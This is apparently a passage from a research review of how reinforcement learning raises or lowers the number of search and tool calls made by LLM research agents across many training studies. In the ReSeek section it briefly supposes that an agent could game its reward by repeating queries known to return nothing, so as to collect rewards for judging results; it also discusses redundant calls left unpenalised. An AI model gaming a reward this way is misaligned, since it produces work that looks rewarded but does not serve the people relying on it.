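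Worsening simulated results could also make an agent search more, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because the number of turns rises sharply and then stays level while the results keep getting worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's growing ability to retrieve relevant documents. They also trained the same model with the share of noisy documents fixed at half, so worsening results could not have caused any rise in turns in that run. However, they report only the run's accuracy, which was slightly lower (34.8% against 36.1%).

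The simulator also has the answer to the whole question in its prompt, so a useful document it writes for a query about an intermediate step might reveal that answer. An agent trained this way may need fewer searches than one that has to follow the same chain of facts through Wikipedia.

### A model that would not search

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen searches that the model makes. When Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the answer reward from the start, the model answered from memory without using the search engine.

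To get the agent to search, R1-Searcher first rewarded searching itself. For 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct formatting, whatever its answer. Training then dropped the search reward and scored answers by F1, with a penalty of 2 for bad formatting. Since a rollout earned the same 0.5 for one search as for eight, the search reward can explain why the Llama agent searched at all but not why it would search several times. Even so, R1-Searcher is weaker evidence than Search-R1 or ReSearch about what an outcome reward does on its own.

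### Stored web pages and replayed results

Wikipedia is tidier than the web, so an agent trained on it might learn habits that fail elsewhere. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on ClueWeb22, a stored snapshot of the web, and then tested them on live search. Both models first imitated 6,300 successful trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They then went through 84,500 reinforcement learning rollouts, each of which earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

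The skill carried over to live search. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 55.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 66.0% after reinforcement learning with Coelho and colleagues' own method, and the larger model's rose from 64.1% to 71.3%. Song and colleagues' R1-Searcher similarly did better on one benchmark with Google than with the Wikipedia copy it had trained on. An agent that has learned to search offline can evidently use those skills on the live web, so a developer can't assume that behaviour learned offline won't appear there.

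Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) replaced live search with replayed results in *MTA-Agent*. Their agents answer questions about images using tools that include web search, reverse image search, a page reader and text extraction from images. The researchers saved the tools' results while creating the training questions. In the replay run, software compares each new request with the saved ones and returns the result of the closest match if its cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, exceeds 0.75. Otherwise the agent gets an error.

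An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% across six benchmarks before training, 46.3% after training on replayed results and 48.7% after training with real tools. Replay produced about four fifths of the improvement that real tools did. However, it gives an agent less reason to explore, because an unusual query is likely to return an error. Peng and colleagues report no turn counts for the replay run, so it is unclear whether the agent's number of searches grew as much as it did with real tools.

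The growth the paper reports comes from training with real tools. Before training, the agent averaged 2.27 turns, and 62% of its attempts ended after one or two. After 100 training steps, it averaged 4.28 turns, and 32% of attempts reached the six-turn limit, so a higher limit might have raised the average. The paper's conclusion gives different averages, 1.76 and 3.62. These probably describe only the MMSearch benchmark, because 1.76 matches the untrained 32-billion-parameter model's average there.

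### Better searching, harder questions or habit

The questions an agent faces can change during training, and harder ones tend to take more searches. To test the effect of difficulty, Song and colleagues graded questions by how many attempts another model needed to answer them correctly, then trained one Qwen2.5-7B agent on each of two sets. One set included questions that took more than 20 attempts, and the other replaced those with questions that took 10 to 20. The agent trained on the harder set searched more and scored slightly higher on average across three benchmarks (60.8% against 58.8%). However, the search counts come from the training logs, where each agent was answering its own set of questions, so the harder questions may have needed more searches without making the agent more inclined to search in general.

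Coelho and colleagues' method changes the mix of questions by design. It returns a question to the pool if its rollouts all succeed or all fail, and removes the question once the model has learned from it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a growing share of the remaining questions were ones it kept getting wrong. Many of these require following a chain of links or search results, which takes more turns. Suppose an agent always spends two turns on an easy question and five on a hard one. If the share of hard questions rises from half to three quarters, its average goes from 3.5 turns to 4.25 with no change in its behaviour. In the 4-billion-parameter run, by contrast, questions that the model always answered correctly grew to nearly half of those sampled, which would tend to pull the average down.

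The type of question affects whether the agent uses more turns or more queries. Some of Coelho and colleagues' questions require a comparison, such as which of four rulers was youngest on first taking the throne. The agent can send up to three queries per turn, and on comparisons it used fewer turns but more queries per turn, although the reward didn't encourage this. A shift towards comparisons could therefore reduce the number of turns while increasing the number of queries.

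Peng and colleagues test the agent on the same benchmarks before and after training, so harder questions can't explain why its average rose from 2.27 turns to 4.28. Its behaviour must have changed, but the rules for ending an attempt make the increase harder to interpret. The agent can stop early only if it asks to stop and gives a confidence above 0.7, so a model that learned to report lower confidence would take more turns. An attempt also ends after two failed tool calls in a row. Malformed calls may have inflated the early turn count for Sun and colleagues, but here they would have cut attempts short, so learning the right format would lengthen them. The two-failure rule can't account for the 32% of untrained attempts that ended after a single turn.

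The agent used some tools in more attempts and others in fewer. The share of attempts with at least one web search rose from 72% to 99%, and the share with a reverse image search rose from 55% to 79%. Page reading fell to 24% and text extraction to 16%. This pattern fits a learned task strategy better than a general tendency to seek information, which would give the agent little reason to cut back on two ways of getting it. However, the figures show only whether the agent used a tool in an attempt, not how often.

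There is good evidence that much of the searching helps. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and its average exact-match score was 0.276, compared with 0.431 for the version that could search. Song and colleagues give an example in which an extra search led to the right answer. Asked when the last British king from the House of Hanover died, a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning wrongly recalled that the king was George III, searched for the date of his death and answered 1820. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the king's name, then for the date of William IV's death, and correctly answered 1837.

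The benefit was much less consistent for a smaller model. Jin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.303 with search and 0.229 without. But on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop questions, the version with search scored only 0.088, while the version without it scored 0.224. A model can evidently learn to search and still lose accuracy on some kinds of question if it reads the results badly.

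The best hint of unnecessary searching comes from a comparison of two training methods. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same questions with GRPO and with REINFORCE++. Rewards were similar during training, but the GRPO agent searched more often and wrote longer responses. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 59.0% with GRPO and 58.9% with REINFORCE++. GRPO did worse on HotpotQA and better on Bamboogle, where its 5.6-point lead amounts to seven questions.

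So the amount of searching can depend on the training method as well as on the reward and the questions. The GRPO agent's extra searches may have been useless, like the fourth search in the worked example, or they may have helped on some questions and hurt on others. Song and colleagues could have tested this by capping the GRPO agent at the other agent's number of searches and checking whether its accuracy fell.

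## Training curves with live web search

Agents trained on the live web make from a few tool calls per question to more than a hundred. Their developers also tend to start from stronger models, write harder questions, set higher turn limits and add a browser, so the larger counts don't show how much live search itself contributes.

Gao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training on live search. They trained agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters on a stored copy of Wikipedia, trained others of the same sizes on the web, and tested all four on the web with seven question-answering datasets. A judge model accepted 62.9% of the answers from the smaller Wikipedia-trained agent and 61.7% from the smaller web-trained one. For the larger agents the figures were 65.6% and 64.5%, although the web-trained agent had the higher F1 score, 61.5 to 60.0. Zheng and colleagues had argued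 that training on the real web is essential, partly because their agent beat R1-Searcher, which had trained on Wikipedia, by 72.8% to 65.6% on Bamboogle. When Gao and colleagues retested both agents, the gap was 76.8% to 72.0%, or six questions out of 125. Training on the live web doesn't seem to make agents perform very differently on short factual questions.

### Growth at every level of difficulty

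Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 4,096 rollouts per step, sixteen for each of 256 questions. The agent's F1 score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55. They grouped the questions by number of hops and plotted the average number of tool calls for each group, with a limit of ten calls. The average rose in all four groups. It leveled off in three, but for four-hop questions it was still rising after step 34, by which point the agent had trained on about 8,700 questions.

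Sorting the questions this way removes most of the problem that affected some fixed-corpus curves, where a shift towards harder questions could raise the average without any change in the agent. The pattern also fits a learned task strategy, since a four-hop question has more facts to find and additional calls should keep helping for longer. A search habit could also raise all four averages, but it wouldn't explain why growth stopped first on the easier questions. Response length kept rising in every group, so on the easier questions the agent continued to write more after its tool calls had levelled off.

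Zheng and colleagues print one rollout in which the agent finds the right answer with its first tool call and then makes further calls to verify it. They count this as a strength, and it could be one on the open web, where a first result may well be wrong. But as with the perfume question, the agent would have received the same reward without checking.

The call count also leaves out much of the reading, because opening a page counts as one call no matter how many segments the separate reading agent reads.

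### Forty calls, seventy or more than a hundred

On fixed-corpus search, Gao and colleagues' agents reached about six queries per rollout, well short of the 32-turn limit. Jin and colleagues' training curve showed two at most. Late in training, Gao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model also learned to open pages. Their 7-billion-parameter model never did, and they suspect that it was too small to learn to summarize long pages. Page reading did not rise with searching, which would be expected if training reinforces only the calls that a model can turn into correct answers.

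"Beyond Ten Turns" trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on the live web with a search engine, a browser and a limit of 128 turns. A language model judged the answers. The paper's discussion of training reports a maximum of around 40 tool calls at step 200, with peaks of up to 70, and more than 150,000 generated tokens. Its abstract gives higher figures of more than 100 turns of tool calls and more than 400,000 tokens.

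The two sets of figures probably come from different stages of the project. Gao and colleagues revised the paper three times between August and October 2025, and the last revision lists two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. Its abstract gives the second checkpoint's scores, which are 51.1% on xBench-DeepSearch and 58.7% on GAIA, two collections of difficult research questions. The first checkpoint scored 42.1% and 52.8%. The figures of 40 calls, 70 calls and 150,000 tokens seem to describe the first checkpoint and to have stayed in the text when the abstract changed. The abstract of a later conference version, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, omits the claim about 100 turns and gives only the limit of 128 actions.

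None of these numbers is an average. "A maximum of around 40" presumably describes the longest rollout in a typical batch, and 70 is presumably an occasional extreme. The longest rollout can be far above the average just by chance. If an agent had a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each call, its rollouts would average ten calls, but the longest of a thousand would usually have about 70. The maximum could also grow because a few rollouts got stuck, while most stayed the same length.

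The gain in accuracy is much clearer than the growth in typical tool use. Before reinforcement learning, the agent scored 28.7% on xBench-DeepSearch and 43.7% on GAIA.

### A discount on long solutions

After training, Kimi-Researcher averaged 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web addresses per task. Moonshot AI does not report how many steps the agent took before training, so these averages don't show how much of the activity came from reinforcement learning. They are still informative because they are high even though the reward favoured shorter solutions.

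The company's discount multiplies an action's reward by γ for every later step. If γ is 0.95, the first action receives 0.81 of the reward in a 5-step solution and 0.38 in a 20-step one. To have the same expected reward, a first action that leads to 20-step solutions therefore has to succeed about 2.2 times as often as one that leads to 5-step solutions. For example, if the 5-step solutions succeed 30% of the time, the 20-step solutions have to succeed 65% of the time.

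The pressure depends heavily on γ, whose value Moonshot AI doesn't report. If γ were 0.99, the long route would need to work only 35% of the time. The discount is also weakest at the end of a rollout. With γ at 0.95, a redundant check just before the answer still earns 95% of the reward, although it lowers the reward for every earlier step by 5%. The agent's long rollouts therefore suggest that many of the steps were worth taking, but some may not have been.

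In an early ablation, a model trained with context management, which discards unneeded documents, used 30% more iterations than one trained without it. Moonshot AI says that this let the model acquire more information and perform better. The result suggests that room in the context window partly explains the growth in searches, since an agent that runs out of space may stop even if it has learned that another search would help.

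Over the whole of training, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

The research agent in *MiroThinker* (2025), by the MiroMind Team, can make up to 600 tool calls on one task. This is the turn limit in the team's tests, and the team does not claim that the agent typically makes close to 600 calls. That many calls fit into a context window of 256,000 tokens only because the software keeps the five most recent tool results and drops the older ones.

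The evidence for growth comes from comparing two versions of the 30-billion-parameter model on the same four benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the agent's trajectories were substantially longer than after SFT on all four, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher on average. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference, because between the two stages the team also trained the model on pairs of trajectories, teaching it to prefer those that ended in a correct answer.

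The reward depends on correctness, with a penalty for bad formatting, but the team also removes some rollouts before the update. One filter discards wrong rollouts that stopped early "without meaningful exploration". Its direct effect should be to discourage searching, although it sounds like a way to encourage it. Suppose a group has four short rollouts and four long ones, and two of each are correct. The update then favours neither length. Removing the two short failures leaves only correct short rollouts, so the update favours short ones. A second filter discards wrong rollouts that repeat the same action in a loop, so some long failures also go unpenalised. A third removes correct rollouts with redundant retries, so the agent gets no credit for those. The combined effect of the three filters is hard to determine, but they clearly don't amount to a simple bonus for longer searches.

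The agent calls tools more often after reinforcement learning, and the team acknowledges that "a portion of these invocations yield marginal or redundant contributions". They don't say how large that portion is. An outcome reward with no penalty for tool calls should produce an agent that improves, here by 8 to 10 points, while making some useless calls, as in the worked example where the third search helps a little and the fourth does nothing.

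### Two runs from late 2026

Some developers now pay for tool calls directly. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on the live web with a bonus for calls in rollouts whose answers earn at least partial credit. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and repetition, the reward for a rollout with *N* tool calls is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} \times \left(1 + \min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\right)$$

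Here *R*<sub>acc</sub> is 0.9 for a fully correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus reaches its maximum of 15% at thirty calls.

The training method can magnify the bonus's small effect because, like GRPO, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all sixteen rollouts in a group are fully correct. Under a pure outcome reward, every advantage would be zero. With the bonus, if eight rollouts made ten calls and earned 0.945 while the other eight made twenty and earned 0.990, their advantages would be −1 and +1. The 0.045 difference would push the model as hard as the difference between right and wrong answers would in an evenly split group.

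Tool calls rose during training and then leveled off. The finished agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, and one rollout in twenty reached about 97 or more. The bonus stops at thirty calls, so it doesn't directly reward later ones. But a model trained to keep calling tools up to that point might also continue past it, so the later calls don't clearly show the effect of an outcome reward alone.

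Context again made a large difference. Like MiroThinker, the agent keeps only its five latest tool results. A version trained with the same bonus but without this rule averaged 29.5 calls. It also scored lower on all three test sets, slightly below even the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on each. Rewarding calls evidently doesn't make an agent better at using the results. With a context budget of 64,000 tokens instead of 128,000, tool use fell sharply during training rather than rising.

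Dropping old results can make the agent lose evidence. Nong and colleagues looked at 55 rollouts in which the software had removed a page containing evidence for the answer, and checked whether the agent had first noted the evidence in its reasoning. It had done so in 44 of them. The other 11 were all among the 32 rollouts with more than 40 calls. Some late searches in very long rollouts may therefore be attempts to find lost evidence again.

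The agent generated fewer tokens as it searched more, averaging 6,124 per question in testing, compared with 9,947 for the untrained model. Zheng and colleagues' agent, by contrast, wrote longer responses as training went on.

In *ModalSearcher*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more mixed result from November. Their agent answers questions about text and images using text search, image search from a description, and reverse image search. It can also open web pages. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then used reinforcement learning on the live web, rewarding correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls.

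Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to repeat similar or identical queries when it couldn't find a clue. Early in training, nearly 20% of rollouts hit the turn limit. That share fell as accuracy rose, and repeated searches declined too. We can't infer the average rollout length from this, since ordinary rollouts could have become longer while the stuck ones became shorter. But the decline does show that reinforcement learning can reduce the most excessive searching without a penalty for each call.

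The finished agent made fewer searches in total than the original model on two benchmarks and more on two others. On questions that require visual evidence, it searched for images by description at least once in 93.4% of cases, up from 37.9% for the original model, and the share of those searches that repeated an earlier one fell from 70.8% to 51.6%. These comparisons combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

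| Run | Starting model | Limit | What the developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 tool calls | Average calls rise at every difficulty level |
| Gao and colleagues, Wikipedia | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | 32 turns | Queries rise to about 6 |
| Gao and colleagues, live web | QwQ-32B | 128 turns | Longest rollouts reach about 40 to 70 calls, later over 100 |
| Moonshot AI | Internal Kimi model | More than 50 iterations possible | Finished agent averages 23 steps |
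| *MiroThinker* | 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | 600 turns in testing | Longer trajectories than after SFT |
| Nong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 128,000 tokens of context | Calls rise, then settle; finished agent averages 54.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | A turn limit, which nearly 20% of rollouts hit at the peak | Total searches rise on two benchmarks and fall on two |

### Questions that require search

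Developers trained all of these agents on questions they had deliberately chosen or written so that searching would help answer them, rather than on an ordinary mix. This makes growth in searches more likely under any reward for correct answers.

Zheng and colleagues dropped every question that the untrained model answered correctly without search in any of ten attempts, to stop the agent from relying on memorized answers. A question that the model can answer from memory 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of surviving this filter, and one that it answers 10% of the time is still more likely to be dropped than kept. The agent therefore saw very few questions from which it could have learned that searching was unnecessary.

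Gao and colleagues filtered questions by difficulty as well as by how much search they needed. They trained a model on 304,000 existing questions and had it attempt each one sixteen times. They kept a question only if the model got it right at least once but less than half the time, and needed more than one search turn. This left about 16,000 questions, roughly one in twenty.

Gao and colleagues also built an agent to write harder questions. One example starts with "When was Michael P. Hein born?" The agent first replaces his name with a description of him as the County Executive of Ulster County, New York, who allowed the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep running between two towns. It then makes a detail vaguer by changing the railroad's name to "a historic mountain railway". The original question takes one search, but answering the final version requires identifying the official before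 looking up his date of birth. The agent started from about 14,000 questions and produced 25,624 that passed its checks, with an average of four added facts and two vaguer details each. The researchers discarded those that QwQ-32B could answer without tools.

Throughout training, the update also excludes questions on which every rollout gets the same reward. As the agent improves, more of the excluded questions will be ones it always gets right, so the questions it learns from will become harder.

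Moonshot AI wrote tasks that call for tools and removed trivial ones by checking whether a model could solve them in several attempts. The MiroMind Team blurred facts much as Gao and colleagues did, turning "Paris" into "a European capital". Yin and colleagues hid the names of people and places, and avoided telling the agent when to look for an image.

These choices are reasonable for training a good researcher, but they mean that the developers largely intended the rise in counts. They also leave almost no cases in the training data that distinguish a learned strategy for the task from a habit of searching.

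### Whether more calls produce better answers

Accuracy and tool use rise together in most of these runs, but reinforcement learning also improves how an agent words its queries, reads pages and combines facts. The agent's accuracy might have improved nearly as much if the number of calls had stayed the same. Measuring the effect of the extra calls alone requires changing the number of calls without changing the model.

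Gao and colleagues forced their trained QwQ-32B agent to use tools for at least a set number of turns. As they raised the minimum, the agent's average accuracy rose across three sets of multi-step questions, GAIA, xBench-DeepSearch and Frames. The extra turns must have caused the improvement, because nothing else differed. So without the minimum, the agent was stopping too soon on some questions, even though training had greatly lengthened its rollouts. On other questions, the extra turns may have been useless or led the agent away from a correct answer, which the average would not show.

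Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, capped the number of turns and did no training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, the first 100 questions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. At each turn, they told the model how many turns remained and how many tool calls to make. When it reached the limit, it had to answer with the information it had found.

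| Turn limit | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns used, one call per turn | 9.7 | 20.3 | 31.9 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| Accuracy, one call per turn (%) | 44 | 55 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 67 |
| Accuracy, three calls per turn (%) | 48 | 68 | 66 | 68 | 73 | not tested |
| Accuracy, eight calls per turn (%) | 56 | 67 | 65 | 63 | not tested | not tested |

Without tools, the model got 8% right. With one call per turn, accuracy rose steeply at first, then more slowly, and stopped rising once the turn limit passed 150. By then most rollouts were ending on their own, so raising the limit affected only the longest ones, and the extra turns didn't lead those to correct answers. With eight calls per turn, accuracy peaked at a limit of 25 turns and then fell slightly. With only 100 questions, chance could account for a drop from 67% to 63%, or from 70% to 67%, so the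 evidence for the levelling off is stronger than the evidence for the decline.

How the agent makes its calls matters more than the total number. With a limit of 25 turns, an agent making three calls per turn used about 48 calls per question and reached 68% accuracy, while one making eight per turn used more than 100 and reached 67%. When Lin and colleagues told the model to start with three calls per turn and reduce the number later, it got 74% right. When it started with one and increased the number, it got 63% right and took 50% more turns. Searching widely at the start can give the model more information for choosing a direction, whereas many late searches may only extend a line of inquiry that has already gone wrong.

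In the same study, the open model Qwen3-235B, a weaker searcher, gained very little from extra calls. When it went from one call per turn to three, its average number of turns rose from 18.5 to 52.1. It made about eight times as many calls, but the share of questions it answered correctly rose only from 8% to 11%. GPT-5 got 44% right with fewer than ten calls. An agent can make many calls and still search poorly, and more calls alone would not have produced the improvements in these training runs.

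The results from the forced minimum and the caps are both consistent with each additional call helping less than the one before. On this reading, Gao and colleagues' agent stopped while more calls would still have helped, and GPT-5 reached the point where they added little after about 50 turns on average. That point will depend on the agent and the questions. A rising call count during training could be useful up to that point and wasteful beyond it, so the count alone doesn't show whether the extra calls help.

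The most direct evidence about an agent whose searching changed during training comes from removing its tools. Yin and colleagues removed the tool that finds images from a description, then retested both their trained agent and the original model. On VisBrowse, a benchmark that calls for visual evidence, the trained agent lost 9.2 points and the original model lost 4.1. On two mostly textual benchmarks, where the trained agent rarely used the tool, it lost only 1.6 and 1.0 points. The agent had increased its use of image search mainly where the results helped it answer, as we would expect if it had learned a strategy for the task. When they removed every tool, the trained agent's average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 14.4%, almost the same as the original model's 14.0%.

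## Training runs in which search and tool use fall

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents search more. *QuarkMedSearch* took Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained for web research, and trained it to imitate trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens before starting reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.8 if the answer was correct but in the wrong format, and 0 for a wrong answer. It did not depend on the number of searches, yet responses got steadily shorter as the reward rose.

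The number of tool calls per correctly answered question also fell after reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese version of BrowseComp, it fell 15%, from 28.09 to 24.01. On the English version it fell 7%, from 40.03 to 37.12. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the Chinese version and 1.6 points on the English version.

Because these averages include only correct answers, newly solved easy questions could have lowered them, but not by this much. Even if every additional correct answer had taken no calls, the averages would have dropped only to about 27.0 and 38.7. The fall could still be explained if the agent stopped solving many long questions and began solving short ones, but the shorter responses during training make that less likely.

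A better explanation is that the agent had often been reaching its limits of 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, it failed to finish 32% of the Chinese questions and 42% of the English ones within those limits. Afterwards, it failed to finish 28% and 37%. In testing, when an agent overflows its context, the software makes it answer with whatever it has found. Long searches could therefore lower the chance of a correct answer, even though the reward didn't penalize them.

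The developers had already tried to keep the demonstrations short by picking the correct trajectory with the fewest actions for each question and filtering out trajectories with repeated queries. So the agent's trajectories were long before it cut back, but the demonstrations had not been deliberately padded.

### A fall that ends above the original model

*SearchArt* (2026), by Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team, reports a similar fall in a 27-billion-parameter model. The model first imitated trajectories of 3 to 100 turns produced by larger Qwen models. Early in reinforcement learning, its average number of tool calls dropped sharply, then levelled off while the reward kept improving.

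This drop is weaker evidence about outcome rewards, because part of the reward depends on length. A rollout earns the full length bonus if it takes 20 to 70 of the 100 allowed turns. The bonus shrinks to zero at 80 turns and becomes a growing penalty after that. The reward also penalizes rollouts of fewer than ten turns. The team added a penalty for redundant calls after finding that many rollouts overflowed the context because the agent kept making repetitive searches that found little. Any of these terms could have caused the drop.

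The finished agent still searches more than the original Qwen3.5-27B, averaging 37.6 turns on BrowseComp compared with 34.1. The median is 20 turns for both, so the extra turns come from the longest attempts. One attempt in ten now takes about 99 turns or more, up from 81. Imitation presumably added more turns than reinforcement learning later removed. The project could therefore count as a rise or a fall, depending on whether the comparison begins before or after imitation.

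Comparing the number of tool calls at the start and end of reinforcement learning can miss changes in between. The agent in *SciLENS* (2026), which does scientific research with twelve tools, started reinforcement learning at about 48 calls per attempt. Within 1,200 training steps, it made fewer calls, then more, then fewer again. Its reward combines several measures of quality, so it is hard to tell which of them caused each change.

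### Three training methods on the same questions

*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* compares the method it introduces, SARL, with two earlier methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek. All three agents start from Qwen2.5-7B and train on the same 45,000 questions with a limit of 32 turns.

Unique queries rise with SARL and fall with AutoRefine and ReSeek. The AutoRefine agent almost stopped searching, but the ReSeek agent made the most searches of all when repeated queries are counted. The table gives results on two sets of multi-hop questions, with Search-R1 retrained on the same data for comparison.

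| Method | Searches, HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Searches, MuSiQue | Accuracy, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 7.9 | 61.4% | 9.2 | 27.2% |
| ReSeek | 8.8 | 43.6% | 16.0 | 15.7% |
| AutoRefine | 0.8 | 35.6% | 0.6 | 8.6% |
| Search-R1 | 3.2 | 48.4% | 5.8 | 17.2% |

SARL adds a review to each rollout. After the agent answers, the same model reads through the rollout in a fresh context, lists what the question requires and judges whether the search was complete. If it judges the search incomplete, the software adds the review to the original rollout and the agent continues. For a rollout with *n* reviews, the reward is

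$$R = r_{\text{final}} \times 0.8^{\,n-1} + 0.5\,r_{\text{assess}}$$

Here *r*<sub>final</sub> is the reward for the final answer. The second term, *r*<sub>assess</sub>, is 1 if the answer is right after a review, −0.1 if it was wrong and stays wrong, and −2 if the review turns a right answer into a wrong one. Searches are not penalized, but a second review reduces the answer reward by a fifth, so the agent does better if it searches thoroughly before it first answers.

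*ReSeek* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the agent for correctly judging whether each set of search results is useful. A separate model checks the judgment by comparing the results with the correct answer. The agent gains 0.3 for a correct judgment, loses 0.6 for accepting useless results, and loses 0.3 for rejecting useful ones. It gains 1 for a correct final answer.

This reward may encourage pointless searches when the turn limit is high. In Li and colleagues' own tests, the agent had at most four turns. Ignoring the discount on later steps, four correct judgments followed by a wrong answer would earn 1.2, less than the 1.3 for one correct judgment and a right answer. With 32 turns, an agent could earn 1.5 by searching five times, correctly rejecting useless results each time and then answering wrongly. It could do this easily by repeating a query known to return nothing useful.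 That would fit the high number of searches, the falling number of unique queries and the collapse in ReSeek's validation scores late in training, though nobody has tested this explanation.

The SARL paper gives another explanation for both rival methods, which is that they make the model write a reflection after every search, and this text builds up in the context over a long rollout. AutoRefine has the model summarize what it has found, with an added reward to encourage this. Its accuracy peaked midway through training and then fell sharply. The SARL paper attributes the fall to a known problem with GRPO, in which training lowers the probability of both correct and incorrect responses until the model stops producing long rollouts. In one example, the agent is asked for the father-in-law of Catherine I, a Latin Empress. It searches once and answers Philip I of Courtenay, but the correct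 answer is Philip III of France.

The three methods differ in their prompts and training software as well as their rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A test within SARL comes closer. A run that kept the reviews but removed the review penalty and the *r*<sub>assess</sub> term peaked in accuracy midway and then dropped, and it ended with less than half as many unique queries as the full version. Another run replaced the reviews with random verdicts of "complete" or "incomplete". Its accuracy ended at 41.2%, compared with 55.5% for normal SARL, so the chance to keep searching was not enough by itself to match SARL's accuracy. As SARL's queries increased, so did the share of relevant documents it found, which suggests that many of the added searches were useful.

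### Chart questions and a newer MiroThinker

In *OPENTHINKIMG*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper fall on a task other than search. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts, using tools that could zoom in, read text or draw reference lines. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Within about 300 steps, tool calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 45.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 59.4% after reinforcement learning.

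MiroThinker 1.7 also performs better than version 1.5 with fewer reasoning turns on complex tasks, according to *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), but reinforcement learning may not be the reason. For the 30-billion-parameter models, *SearchArt* lists BrowseComp scores of 67.9% for version 1.7 and 56.1% for version 1.5. The MiroMind Team credits an extra stage of training before SFT and reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to plan, use tools and summarize results more reliably at each step. The team argues that longer trajectories don't help if the individual steps are poor, because errors build up. Because this compares two finished models, it can't show whether the number of turns rose or fell during reinforcement learning in either one.

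### Whether training moves counts towards what pays

Both the rises and the falls may happen because training moves the number of calls towards whatever number earns the most reward. An agent that starts below that number would search more, and one that starts above it would search less.

Two models averaged less than one call per rollout after SFT, but their call counts moved in opposite directions during reinforcement learning. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trained a model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, after SFT had taught it to use tools, and its average rose to about one call. Su and colleagues' chart model made fewer calls as training went on, though accuracy improved in both models. Because the starting counts were similar, the difference probably came from how much a call helped with each task.

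QuarkMedSearch also fits, because its agent often ran out of room before training and did so less often afterwards. Like the drop in page reading by Peng and colleagues' agent, these falls are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always gives agents a general tendency to gather information.

However, useless calls alone can't explain a fall, because a pure outcome reward doesn't discourage them. Either the chart model's calls were lowering its accuracy, perhaps because a model that small misread the tools' output, or something other than the reward reduced them. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) reports a rapid drop in unnecessary tool use on questions about images and videos, and suggests that the model learned that answering directly was more efficient when the images were simple. But greater efficiency increases the reward only if the reward function accounts for it.

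AutoRefine is a clear exception. Its agent kept cutting searches well beyond the point where doing so could have helped, and its accuracy fell too. ReSeek may be a different kind of exception, if the number of searches that earned the most reward was far higher than the number that gave the best answers.

Like QuarkMedSearch, MiroThinker began reinforcement learning after SFT, but its trajectories got longer, so starting from imitation doesn't predict a fall. If anything, QuarkMedSearch's trajectories should have had more room to lengthen, because it had imitated the shortest correct ones available.

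The difference may come from the agents' call limits and how they handled old tool results. MiroThinker had a limit of 600 calls and dropped old results, while QuarkMedSearch had a limit of 128 and, in its main tests, kept everything it retrieved. A long search was therefore less likely to overflow MiroThinker's context, and the number of calls that earned the most reward may have been higher. But this explanation was devised after the results were known. If the best number of calls is assumed to be wherever the count ended up, the explanation fits every curve, including the one in SciLENS that changed direction twice.

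To test it properly, developers would need to estimate the best number of calls before reinforcement learning begins. They could make the starting model stop early on some attempts and continue longer on others, as Gao and colleagues did with their finished agent, and compare the accuracy of those attempts. They could then predict whether the count would rise or fall. None of these projects reports such a test. QuarkMedSearch comes closest, because before the count fell, its high rate of unfinished attempts was a sign that the agent was searching for too long.

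## Experiments that change the search engine, the turn limit or the starting model

Training the same model several times and changing one condition is a better test of why agents search more than comparing separate projects.

### One model, four search engines

Bowen Jin, who led the work on Search-R1, and colleagues tested the effect of changing the search engine in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon et al., 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four search engines that drew on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and kept the other conditions the same. Each run used PPO and questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and lasted up to 600 steps. Each search returned three passages.

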